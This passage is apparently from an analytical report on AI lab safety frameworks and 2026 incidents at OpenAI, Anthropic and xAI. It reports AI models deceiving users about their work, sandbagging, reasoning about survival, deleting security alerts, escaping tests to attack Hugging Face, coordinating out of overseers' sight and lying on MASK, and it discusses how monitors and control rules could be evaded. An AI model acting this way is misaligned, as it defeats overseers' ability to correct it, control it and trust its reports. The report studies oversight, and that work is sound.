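OpenAI had a good reason to put the requirement there, because a model that can break out of its test environment or disable monitoring could stop OpenAI from tracking any other risk. But a model can also sabotage research without hacking skill. For example, if it has permission to grade safety tests, it can pass a bad answer. The AI Lab Watch post also argues that High self-improvement should trigger the safeguards, which would cover that case.

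When the requirement applies, OpenAI must address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of five claims. The last column of this table covers how evidence of scheming would affect each claim.

| Claim | Evidence OpenAI suggests | Effect of finding that the model schemes |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot act autonomously | Tests of long-range autonomy | Casts doubt on the tests if the model hides its ability |
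| It has good values | Attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and records of past use | Defeats the claim |
| It follows instructions | Large-scale use or realistic tests | Probably defeats the claim |
| People and other AIs oversee it reliably | Testers imitate or train a hostile agent and see whether monitors catch it | Little, if the monitors catch this kind of scheming |
| The system gives it no way to cause harm | Attempts to break the containment | Little, if the containment holds |

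A finding of scheming would therefore not necessarily end delegation, but OpenAI would then have to rely on oversight or containment. This is sensible if there is good evidence that they work. The suggested test of oversight is demanding because it assumes the agent is hostile, as Google's 2025 framework did.

The weakness is that OpenAI may choose an easier claim. The AI Lab Watch post objects that OpenAI seems willing to rely on behavioural tests, which are weak evidence against scheming. It also points out that OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without stating how much assurance is enough.

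### If a rival releases a riskier system

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards than OpenAI has promised. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

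This makes some sense for misuse, because a strict filter on OpenAI's model prevents less harm if terrorists can already get the same help from an unprotected model. The argument barely applies to delegated research, because a rival's careless release does not make OpenAI's own model less likely to corrupt OpenAI's safety tests. If OpenAI applied its conditions honestly, it would find it hard to use the clause to loosen its internal safeguards against misalignment.

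The AI Lab Watch post supported the clause, partly because it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. The post expressed distrust of OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival, but said a public promise was better than none. OpenAI can also take competitors into account without invoking the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

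### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this was a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but the model was the first to pass all three tests the company used to rule that level out. In one, it completed 80 per cent of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor.

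OpenAI adopted safeguards against misuse, including monitoring users' conversations and restricting suspicious accounts. It had also monitored its own staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it reviewed the models' work only after the fact, so it could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this internal monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

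The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. It alleged that this broke California's new AI safety law, SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied.

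In its defence, OpenAI said that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the case, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

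The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's cybersecurity row, in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists what OpenAI must do requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, without that condition. The critics' reading therefore fits the text better, although OpenAI's version plausibly describes what the rule was for.

The claim of ambiguity has some independent support. A footnote in the AI Lab Watch post had already raised the possibility that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, and had called the framework unclear. But the footnote also weakens OpenAI's explanation that it had only "recently realized" the problem. In November 2025, in its system card for an earlier coding model, OpenAI had predicted that its models would reach High in cybersecurity in the near future. It had time to clarify the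 rule before a model reached the threshold, but did so in the same document that announced the model.

The two readings differ mainly in the burden of proof. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have argued that the model lacked autonomy, which is one of the five permitted claims, but it would have needed tests showing that the model could not act alone. On OpenAI's reading, it needs no safeguards until it concludes that the model is autonomous.

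OpenAI would have struggled to prove the claim. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a public test of work in a computer terminal. Some of its other evidence pointed the other way:

- OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- In one simulation, the model found a key in a log and used it to delete the security alerts that were blocking its attack.
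- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours.

OpenAI treated two uncertain abilities differently. It could not rule out that the model had High cyber ability, so it assumed the model did. It could not reliably measure autonomy either, but it assumed the model lacked it, based on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The second assumption exempted OpenAI from a requirement that, by its own account, its monitoring did not meet. None of this proves that the model could have sabotaged OpenAI's research for weeks unaided.

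The system card's evidence about scheming was mixed. Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception, similar to those of earlier models. It also found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on subjects such as biology, even without being given a goal that would explain this. In some cases, the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. When Apollo told the model to sabotage another model's training, its best score in ten attempts averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and it beat human experts. The tasks were short, and Apollo did not test whether the model could hide the sabotage from realistic monitoring.

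On the critics' reading, OpenAI would have had to address these findings before using the model widely in its own research. The sandbagging would have counted against any claim about the model's values, and the sabotage score would have made good monitoring more important. OpenAI treated the findings as an update on a research category, and on its reading the framework required only that it interpret its capability tests with care.

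The sandbagging result also matters for the self-improvement rating. OpenAI concluded from two tests that GPT-5.3-Codex was below the High threshold. In one, the model tried to reproduce real changes to OpenAI's code. In the other, it had to diagnose 20 past problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. It did about as well as its predecessor on the first test and slightly worse on the second. With only 20 problems, a small drop could easily be due to chance, but a model that held back might also produce one. OpenAI did not describe adjusting these results for sandbagging.

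No public ruling had settled the matter when Nolan's report appeared, and California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had apparently worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

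When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it accepted that its rule applied. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the framework required safeguards even for internal use, because of the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. OpenAI initially restricted Astra's internal use, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. The company monitored all of Astra's work with tools, kept people on call to stop it, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules.

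That is a real limit on research delegation, and the framework helped produce it. But OpenAI had introduced strict controls after the Hugging Face attack and strengthened them when it realised that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, so it is hard to tell how much the rule would have achieved without the incident. OpenAI had promised in February to make its intended meaning explicit in a later version, and it began rewriting the framework after July.

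### Was the research intern below High?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration*, its statement, defined this as a system that does well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete, while people direct the work and set priorities. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had still rated its best public models below High in self-improvement.

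OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High, including Sol, the most capable. In August, OpenAI gave updated versions of two of them the same rating. Sol was still doing substantial AI research. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it post-trained the smaller Luna model on its own from a fairly vague instruction. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, so Sol had the kind of influence over another model that would be useful to a scheming model.

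Outside evidence reasonably supports rating Sol below Critical, the higher threshold, but does not address whether Sol was below High. R&D World reported that METR did not think Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached Critical. METR also tried to measure how long a task Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure.

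The ratings and the September announcement can both be true. An intern is more junior than a mid-career engineer, and being able to do a task is different from having an impact on every researcher's work. The July and August ratings also apply only to particular models, and OpenAI may have used a later one to reach its goal. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A good mid-career engineer would presumably not need that much intervention.

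Still, the gap between the two standards may be small. Suppose a researcher hands over two tasks a week that would each take three days. If explaining and checking each task takes one day, the researcher gains four days a week, nearly as much as from a full-time assistant. If explaining and checking takes two days per task, the gain is only two days. An intern could therefore reach the High threshold just because people spend less time supervising it, and less supervision would also make sabotage harder to notice.

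OpenAI could determine whether its models have reached the High threshold by measuring how much they speed up its researchers compared with 2024. The tests it used to rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex instead measured performance on selected tasks. Those tests are useful as warnings, but the threshold concerns the models' effect on the whole company.

A High rating for the intern would have made little difference to delegation. The framework would have added only security controls, which OpenAI's models already needed because they were rated High in other categories. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity brought much stricter rules than a High rating in self-improvement would have. The overview of Astra's system card prominently gives the cybersecurity rating but does not mention a self-improvement rating.

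### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards, is not independent of the people it advises. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also make decisions without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

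Changes to the framework go through the same process, with no minimum notice period. The AI Lab Watch post predicts that OpenAI will in practice do whatever its leadership wants. The GPT-5.3-Codex case is consistent with this prediction but does not prove it. The Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and outsiders cannot tell whether its members were persuaded by the evidence or saw no point in objecting.

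The group also depends on other staff for its evidence. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams took over separate areas, such as biological and cyber risk, and Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

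OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team. It told TNW that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The previous head, Johannes Heidecke, left in July, according to Fortune (2026). The two sides disagree about whether the team still exists, but agree that a different person leads each area.

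TNW makes a fair argument for such an arrangement: warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists working alongside engineers may notice problems sooner. But safeguards against a misaligned research model depend on several areas at once. To apply its own reading of the rule to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had to combine evidence about hacking with evidence about autonomy and consider whether the model was likely to deceive. The leaders OpenAI described to TNW cover the three tracked categories, but it did not mention anyone responsible for long-range autonomy or undermined safeguards.

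## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models several times, and Anthropic suspended some of its testing and training. Only one of these stops clearly followed a trigger fixed in advance, which concerned a model's ability to hack. In most other cases, the company decided after an incident that it was serious enough to justify stopping.

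| When | What stopped | What prompted it | How long | Trigger written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI: frontier models running code or using internet-capable tools in research clusters | Attack on Hugging Face | Lifted case by case over several weeks | None |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Tests that could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Until each activity met the rules | Critical cybersecurity threshold |
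| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The attack and the Astra results together | Two weeks | In part |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same, plus a need for more evidence of alignment | Start date not public | None for the alignment evidence |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | None |
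| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results on deception and on staying within its instructions | Release shelved | None |
| Summer | Anthropic: external hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Followed intrusions by its models during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | None |
| Autumn | Anthropic: initial training of new advanced models | Not an incident, according to the company | Six weeks | None reported |

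### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI then halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way of running code and then examined each type of work separately. Some work resumed under the new controls, while other work needed further changes first. OpenAI did not cite any clause of its framework for this halt.

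The halt probably restricted delegated research as well as testing, because a model that cannot run code can do few experiments. It applied to every frontier model with these tools, whatever testers had found about that model's honesty, so OpenAI did not need evidence about scheming to act. That was reasonable in an emergency, when OpenAI did not yet know why the agents had attacked.

Any rule that relies on incidents is weaker when the developer is slow to recognise them, as OpenAI was with this attack. At the time, its monitoring focused on the internal deployments and training runs it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run that used tools. A rule requiring a halt after such an attack would have taken effect about a week after the attack ended.

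OpenAI also disclosed in July that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks. Its 2025 framework had no binding trigger for long-range autonomy, so this pause was presumably a matter of judgement too.

### Were the agents scheming?

METR investigated the attack and reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

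The attack was clearly misaligned, but it counts as scheming only if it was also covert. The unauthorised board suggests that the agents worked partly out of their overseers' sight, although an unauthorised channel is not necessarily hidden. If the agents also concealed the attack from the people running the test, it would meet the wider definition of scheming.

METR's finding is weaker evidence of the long-term strategy that Carlsmith described. A model that investigates its scorer may only be trying to get a high score, even by means its developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Carlsmith's schemer also aims for a high score, but as a means to gaining power later. Knowing how the scorer works would help with either aim, so the finding is consistent with both.

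Whether a model is reward hacking or scheming affects what a developer should do next. Better scoring may fix reward hacking, but a schemer would try to do well under any scoring system it understood. A reward hacker can still be a bad choice for safety research, because it might distort a safety test if its own score depended on the result, even if it wasn't trying to escape human control.

METR published its finding more than a month after OpenAI's first halt, so the finding could not have influenced that decision. OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days after METR's report, but no published rule linked the restart to the agents' motive.

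### The threshold OpenAI had written beforehand

While testing Astra, a model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A model reaches this threshold if it can do either of two things:

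- find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI had written the threshold into its framework before it tested Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

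OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened security rules. On 18 August, some training and evaluation of Astra was going ahead, but a significant number of other workloads were still paused because OpenAI had not yet moved them to environments that met the rules. OpenAI monitored Astra for signs of misalignment as well as risky actions, including during training and evaluation.

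This is the clearest case in 2026 of a written trigger restricting what a developer did with a model internally. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold. The threshold concerns only what the model can do, so Astra would have faced the same restrictions whether or not it was scheming. However, OpenAI's response did include monitoring that might catch a model scheming.

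OpenAI had specified the trigger in advance but not all of the protections. It defined and began to introduce many of the stronger security rules only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which is why so much work had to wait. Karnofsky had hoped that tripwires would lead companies to prepare their safeguards early, but OpenAI was still building its safeguards when it reached the tripwire.

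OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to the new environments. This limits the harm a pause does to safety research, whether people or models do the work.

### The pause in reinforcement learning

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In its post of 18 August, it attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Because the attack was an incident and the evidence about Astra related to a written threshold, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have paused for either one alone.

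OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It wanted to use smaller training runs to assess the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, the run restarted on 28 August.

Evidence of scheming in the smaller runs, such as models deceiving their overseers, would have given OpenAI a reason to keep the large run on hold. However, OpenAI did not publish how much evidence it needed or what result would have counted as failure, so outsiders cannot tell whether it restarted the run because the results were good or because it had simply waited long enough.

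Neither the two-week pause nor the hold removed an existing model from research. A company that stops training a model can still use the version it already has. OpenAI's restrictions on tools and on Astra limited delegation more than its pause in training did.

### The halt after 20 September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. The Greek technology site InfoCom relays a TechCrunch report that an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI stopped the run, then halted other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* notes that the halt came amid reports that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks on US government websites.

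According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. For 11 days, it had kept its most capable models from doing much of the work they could have done for its researchers. No other pause in 2026 is known to have restricted delegation so broadly.

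No published clause required such a wide halt. An alert rule OpenAI had introduced in August could have required staff to pause the run where the breach occurred, but it did not cover other runs. OpenAI sensibly judged that a weakness in one environment might affect the rest.

During the halt, OpenAI still used teams of AI agents to search for ways out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found before it resumed training. This was delegated safety research, and OpenAI relied on it to decide when to restart. A scheming agent could have reported several weaknesses but concealed one. OpenAI also had evidence from its monitors, but the restart would have been easier to trust if people had independently checked for weaknesses the agents had not reported.

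Outside evaluators provided only part of that check. METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI announced the restart of training on 23 October, 22 days after it happened.

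OpenAI's stated reasons for restarting were about security, monitoring and its ability to shut work down. In the terms Balesni and colleagues use for safety cases, OpenAI reduced the chance that misbehaviour would cause harm outside the company, without having to show that its models had become less likely to misbehave. Cutting off internet access also gives little protection against sabotaged research.

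### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra depended much more directly on evidence close to scheming. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had or had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

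The first finding counts as scheming in the wide sense if the model acted against its users' wishes, because a model that gives a false account of its actions is concealing them. The second finding is evidence of misalignment but not necessarily of concealment. OpenAI's decision therefore shows that a company can act on behavioural evidence without first catching a model in a serious incident.

OpenAI had no published threshold for either kind of behaviour. Jain compared the new model with its predecessor, and a rule could use the same comparison. For example, OpenAI could promise not to release any model that deceives users more often than the one it replaces. The rule would need a margin for error, since chance alone would make the newer of two equally honest models look worse about half the time. It would also need an absolute limit, or a deceptive predecessor would set a low standard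 for every model that followed.

OpenAI also gave up less by this decision than developers may have to in some future ones. It had started to release GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, and it planned to use the same base model for further training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. When customers also value honesty, safety and commercial interests favor the same decision. The decision would be harder if a model deceived only the people checking its research and customers liked it.

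The reported decision concerned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI said was a separate case from the models it had paused after 20 September. The *Journal*'s account does not describe any restriction on the model's use by OpenAI's own researchers. If they kept using it, they would have faced the problems that OpenAI had protected its customers from.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted its external hacking evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

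Anthropic paused only higher-risk training environments. It apparently did not withdraw Claude from research as a whole, since it estimated that Claude was still leading part of that research in August. Its policy allowed it to pause but did not require it to. The incidents were evidence that models would cross boundaries when a badly configured test let them, but Anthropic had not stated how many intrusions, or how serious, would make it stop.

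Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. The delay was longer than OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses, but it did not prevent existing models from doing research. Delaying the start of training also disrupts a company less than withdrawing a model its staff already depend on.

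### Three rules that OpenAI wrote afterwards

OpenAI turned some of what it had learned into standing rules, the first of which was the August alert rule. Safety, security and research staff receive an urgent alert if monitoring identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

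In late September, OpenAI set out guidelines for safety cases, which would make continued training depend on a written argument about risk. In November, it also described a requirement for a safety review whenever a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

| Part of the rule | Alert rule, August | Safety case guidelines, September | Stage review, November |
|---|---|---|---|
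| Evidence | Automated monitoring of reasoning, actions and internal activity | Tests and documents on alignment, containment and monitoring | Evaluations of the model and its safeguards |
| What stops the work | A likely serious breach that staff cannot dismiss in 30 minutes | A veto, an unanswered urgent alert or a new flaw in the argument | Protections that are insufficient for the model's abilities and access |
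| What it covers | Training and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all tool use by Astra | Frontier reinforcement learning runs | Moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release |
| Who decides | Staff who receive the alert | Senior research and safety leaders | OpenAI, sometimes with its Safety Advisory Group |

The alert rule is the most precise of the three. Anyone who wants work to continue has half an hour after the alert to justify it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, so a run could continue for about an hour after that detection even if everyone met the targets. The company later built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It also set work to stop automatically if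 monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other alerts, most of the delay would now come from people deciding whether to give the order.

The 30-minute alert rule may still not cover sabotaged research. OpenAI's monitors look for theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards, but the rule applies only to likely breaches of a critical security boundary. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers, so closer checks on ordinary research would also be expensive.

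### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how approval would work:

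1. The training team writes its safety case, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the report.
4. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.

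Individual vetoes make it easier for one sceptic to stop a run. If three reviewers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one would notice it 87.5 per cent of the time. But they all read the same case and may make the same mistake, so the dissenting report could be very valuable. All three work for OpenAI, and two of them lead the research that a veto would delay. Zvi would extend vetoes to the board and to technical staff so that the power is not limited to one level of management.

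The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run immediately if someone finds a problem that could undermine its safety case. This would have applied to the breach of 20 September. OpenAI imposed a wide halt first and wrote the general rule eight days later. The rule at least makes it harder for OpenAI to treat a similar breach as an isolated fault.

A finding about scheming could also stop a run under these guidelines. If tests showed that a model lied to its overseers, the dissenting report could cite them and any reviewer could veto further training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also recommends setting limits on how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stopping work if those limits are exceeded. This would be an unusual behavioural trigger for a company to adopt. To be reliable, it would have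 to count cases where a model recognises a test without saying so.

Zvi also thinks OpenAI should count any intent or attempt to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it or the model strategically gives up. This matters for scheming because a blocked attempt reveals as much about the model's goals as a successful one. If OpenAI counted only actual harm, better containment would reduce the number of recorded incidents without making the models more honest.

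Sean Heelan, whom Zvi also quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes reinforcement learning must go ahead, with as few incidents as possible. He thinks it should go ahead only with a guarantee that it will not interfere with other businesses. OpenAI's veto partly addresses this, but the reviewers can still accept the remaining risk. OpenAI also describes the guidelines as a work in progress, so they are easier to change than a board-approved rule would be.

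### Reviews between research, internal use and release

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, covers some of what they leave out by setting three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in restricted environments without live internet access. In the second stage, employees use them for practical work, and in the third, OpenAI makes them available outside the company. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

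The first of these reviews could control whether developers delegate research to a model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that models in internal use may have access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A model that wrote training code alongside employees would need some of that access. OpenAI says it relies more on alignment at this stage, so evidence that a model schemes should make approval harder.

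OpenAI does not specify what result a model needs to pass the review. It judges whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, and it "may" send its determinations to the Safety Advisory Group. A model found to deceive might therefore stay in the research stage or move past it with closer monitoring. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, which makes the second outcome more plausible than before July.

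Some delegated research could also take place before the review. A model in a restricted environment may still generate training data or grade another model's answers, and OpenAI's research stage includes using models as well as training them. Containment limits where the model can go, but researchers who rely on its work may take the results out of the environment.

### No successor yet to the 2025 framework

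In August, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, but it does not appear to have published the revision by the end of November 2026. Its *Safety* news page listed no new version among posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, is a separate document on legal compliance, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

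The 2025 thresholds for AI self-improvement therefore remained in place, and the framework still had no threshold for misalignment. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI said in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI wants the decision to depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices. This states OpenAI's intent clearly, but it is not yet a rule, because it doesn't specify a test or who would judge the result.

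According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed triggers for the whole industry. On 30 November, it suggested that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of ability. The first level would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This would address one of the main difficulties in detecting scheming.

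OpenAI wants to define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom, again citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at research, or at hiding what it does, without a matching change in perplexity. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published about its own models.

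OpenAI cited its September pause as an argument for common standards. It had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by stopping work, without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar rules. Shared triggers could reduce that disadvantage, but only if competitors had to obey them. OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

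## xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the only one of the four developers whose safety framework has put a number on a propensity. From August 2025 until June 2026, xAI's condition for deploying a Grok model was that it lied in fewer than half of the cases in a test called MASK. Anyone could compare a published score with that limit, whereas nobody outside Google can check its judgement that a model is "very unlikely" to have harmful propensities. But xAI released two models that exceeded the limit in at least one mode, and the test had little bearing on whether Grok could be trusted with AI research.

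### The rule

In February 2025, xAI (2025) issued a draft framework for models not yet in development. The company promised an update within three months but took six. In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August, xAI (2025) set its criterion for deployment as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". This was the only numerical limit in the part on losing control of a model, though xAI planned to add others.

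The rule was exact about the evidence and the trigger level but loose elsewhere. xAI assigned risks to "risk owners" without naming them and reserved the right to change its benchmarks. It also wrote that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark, giving the example of a model that could help cyberattackers but would help defenders more.

### How MASK detects a lie

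*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. A model that gives a wrong date because it learned the wrong date is inaccurate but honest, since lying would require it to contradict what it believes.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Testers put the model in a scenario where lying is advantageous and record its response.
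2. They ask about the same matter in a separate scenario to find out what the model believes.
3. They compare the two. The model has lied if its beliefs are consistent and its response explicitly contradicts them.

According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK has more than 1,500 examples covering six kinds of pressure. Some examples push the model to misstate well-known facts or stand by a falsehood it has already told. Others ask it to make up statistics, spread disinformation or continue a draft that contains false claims. In the sixth kind, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. An operator might tell the model that a product failed a safety test and ask it to reassure customers. Testers skip the second step for these examples because the prompt already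 contains the truth.

The dishonesty rate is calculated over all the questions, including those on which the model has no consistent belief. A model with consistent beliefs on only 450 of 1,000 questions could contradict all of those beliefs and score 45 per cent, within xAI's limit. Evasive answers don't count as lies.

In the paper that introduced the test, Ren and colleagues reported that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most leading models did well on existing tests of truthfulness but often lied under pressure. The researchers also found that simple methods, such as adjusting a model's internal representations, could make it more honest.

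### Grok's scores

xAI reports the rate in a model card, a document that summarises its tests of a model.

| Model | Date of card | Version of test and setting | Dishonesty rate | Against the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | MASK, with instructions to be honest | 43% | Below |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 2025 | MASK | 71.9% | Above |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | MASK, with reasoning | 47% | Below |
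| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | MASK, without reasoning | 63% | Above |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | MASK, with reasoning | 49% | Below |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | MASK, without reasoning | 46% | Below |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | Modified MASK, single agent | 27% | Below |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | Limit dropped |
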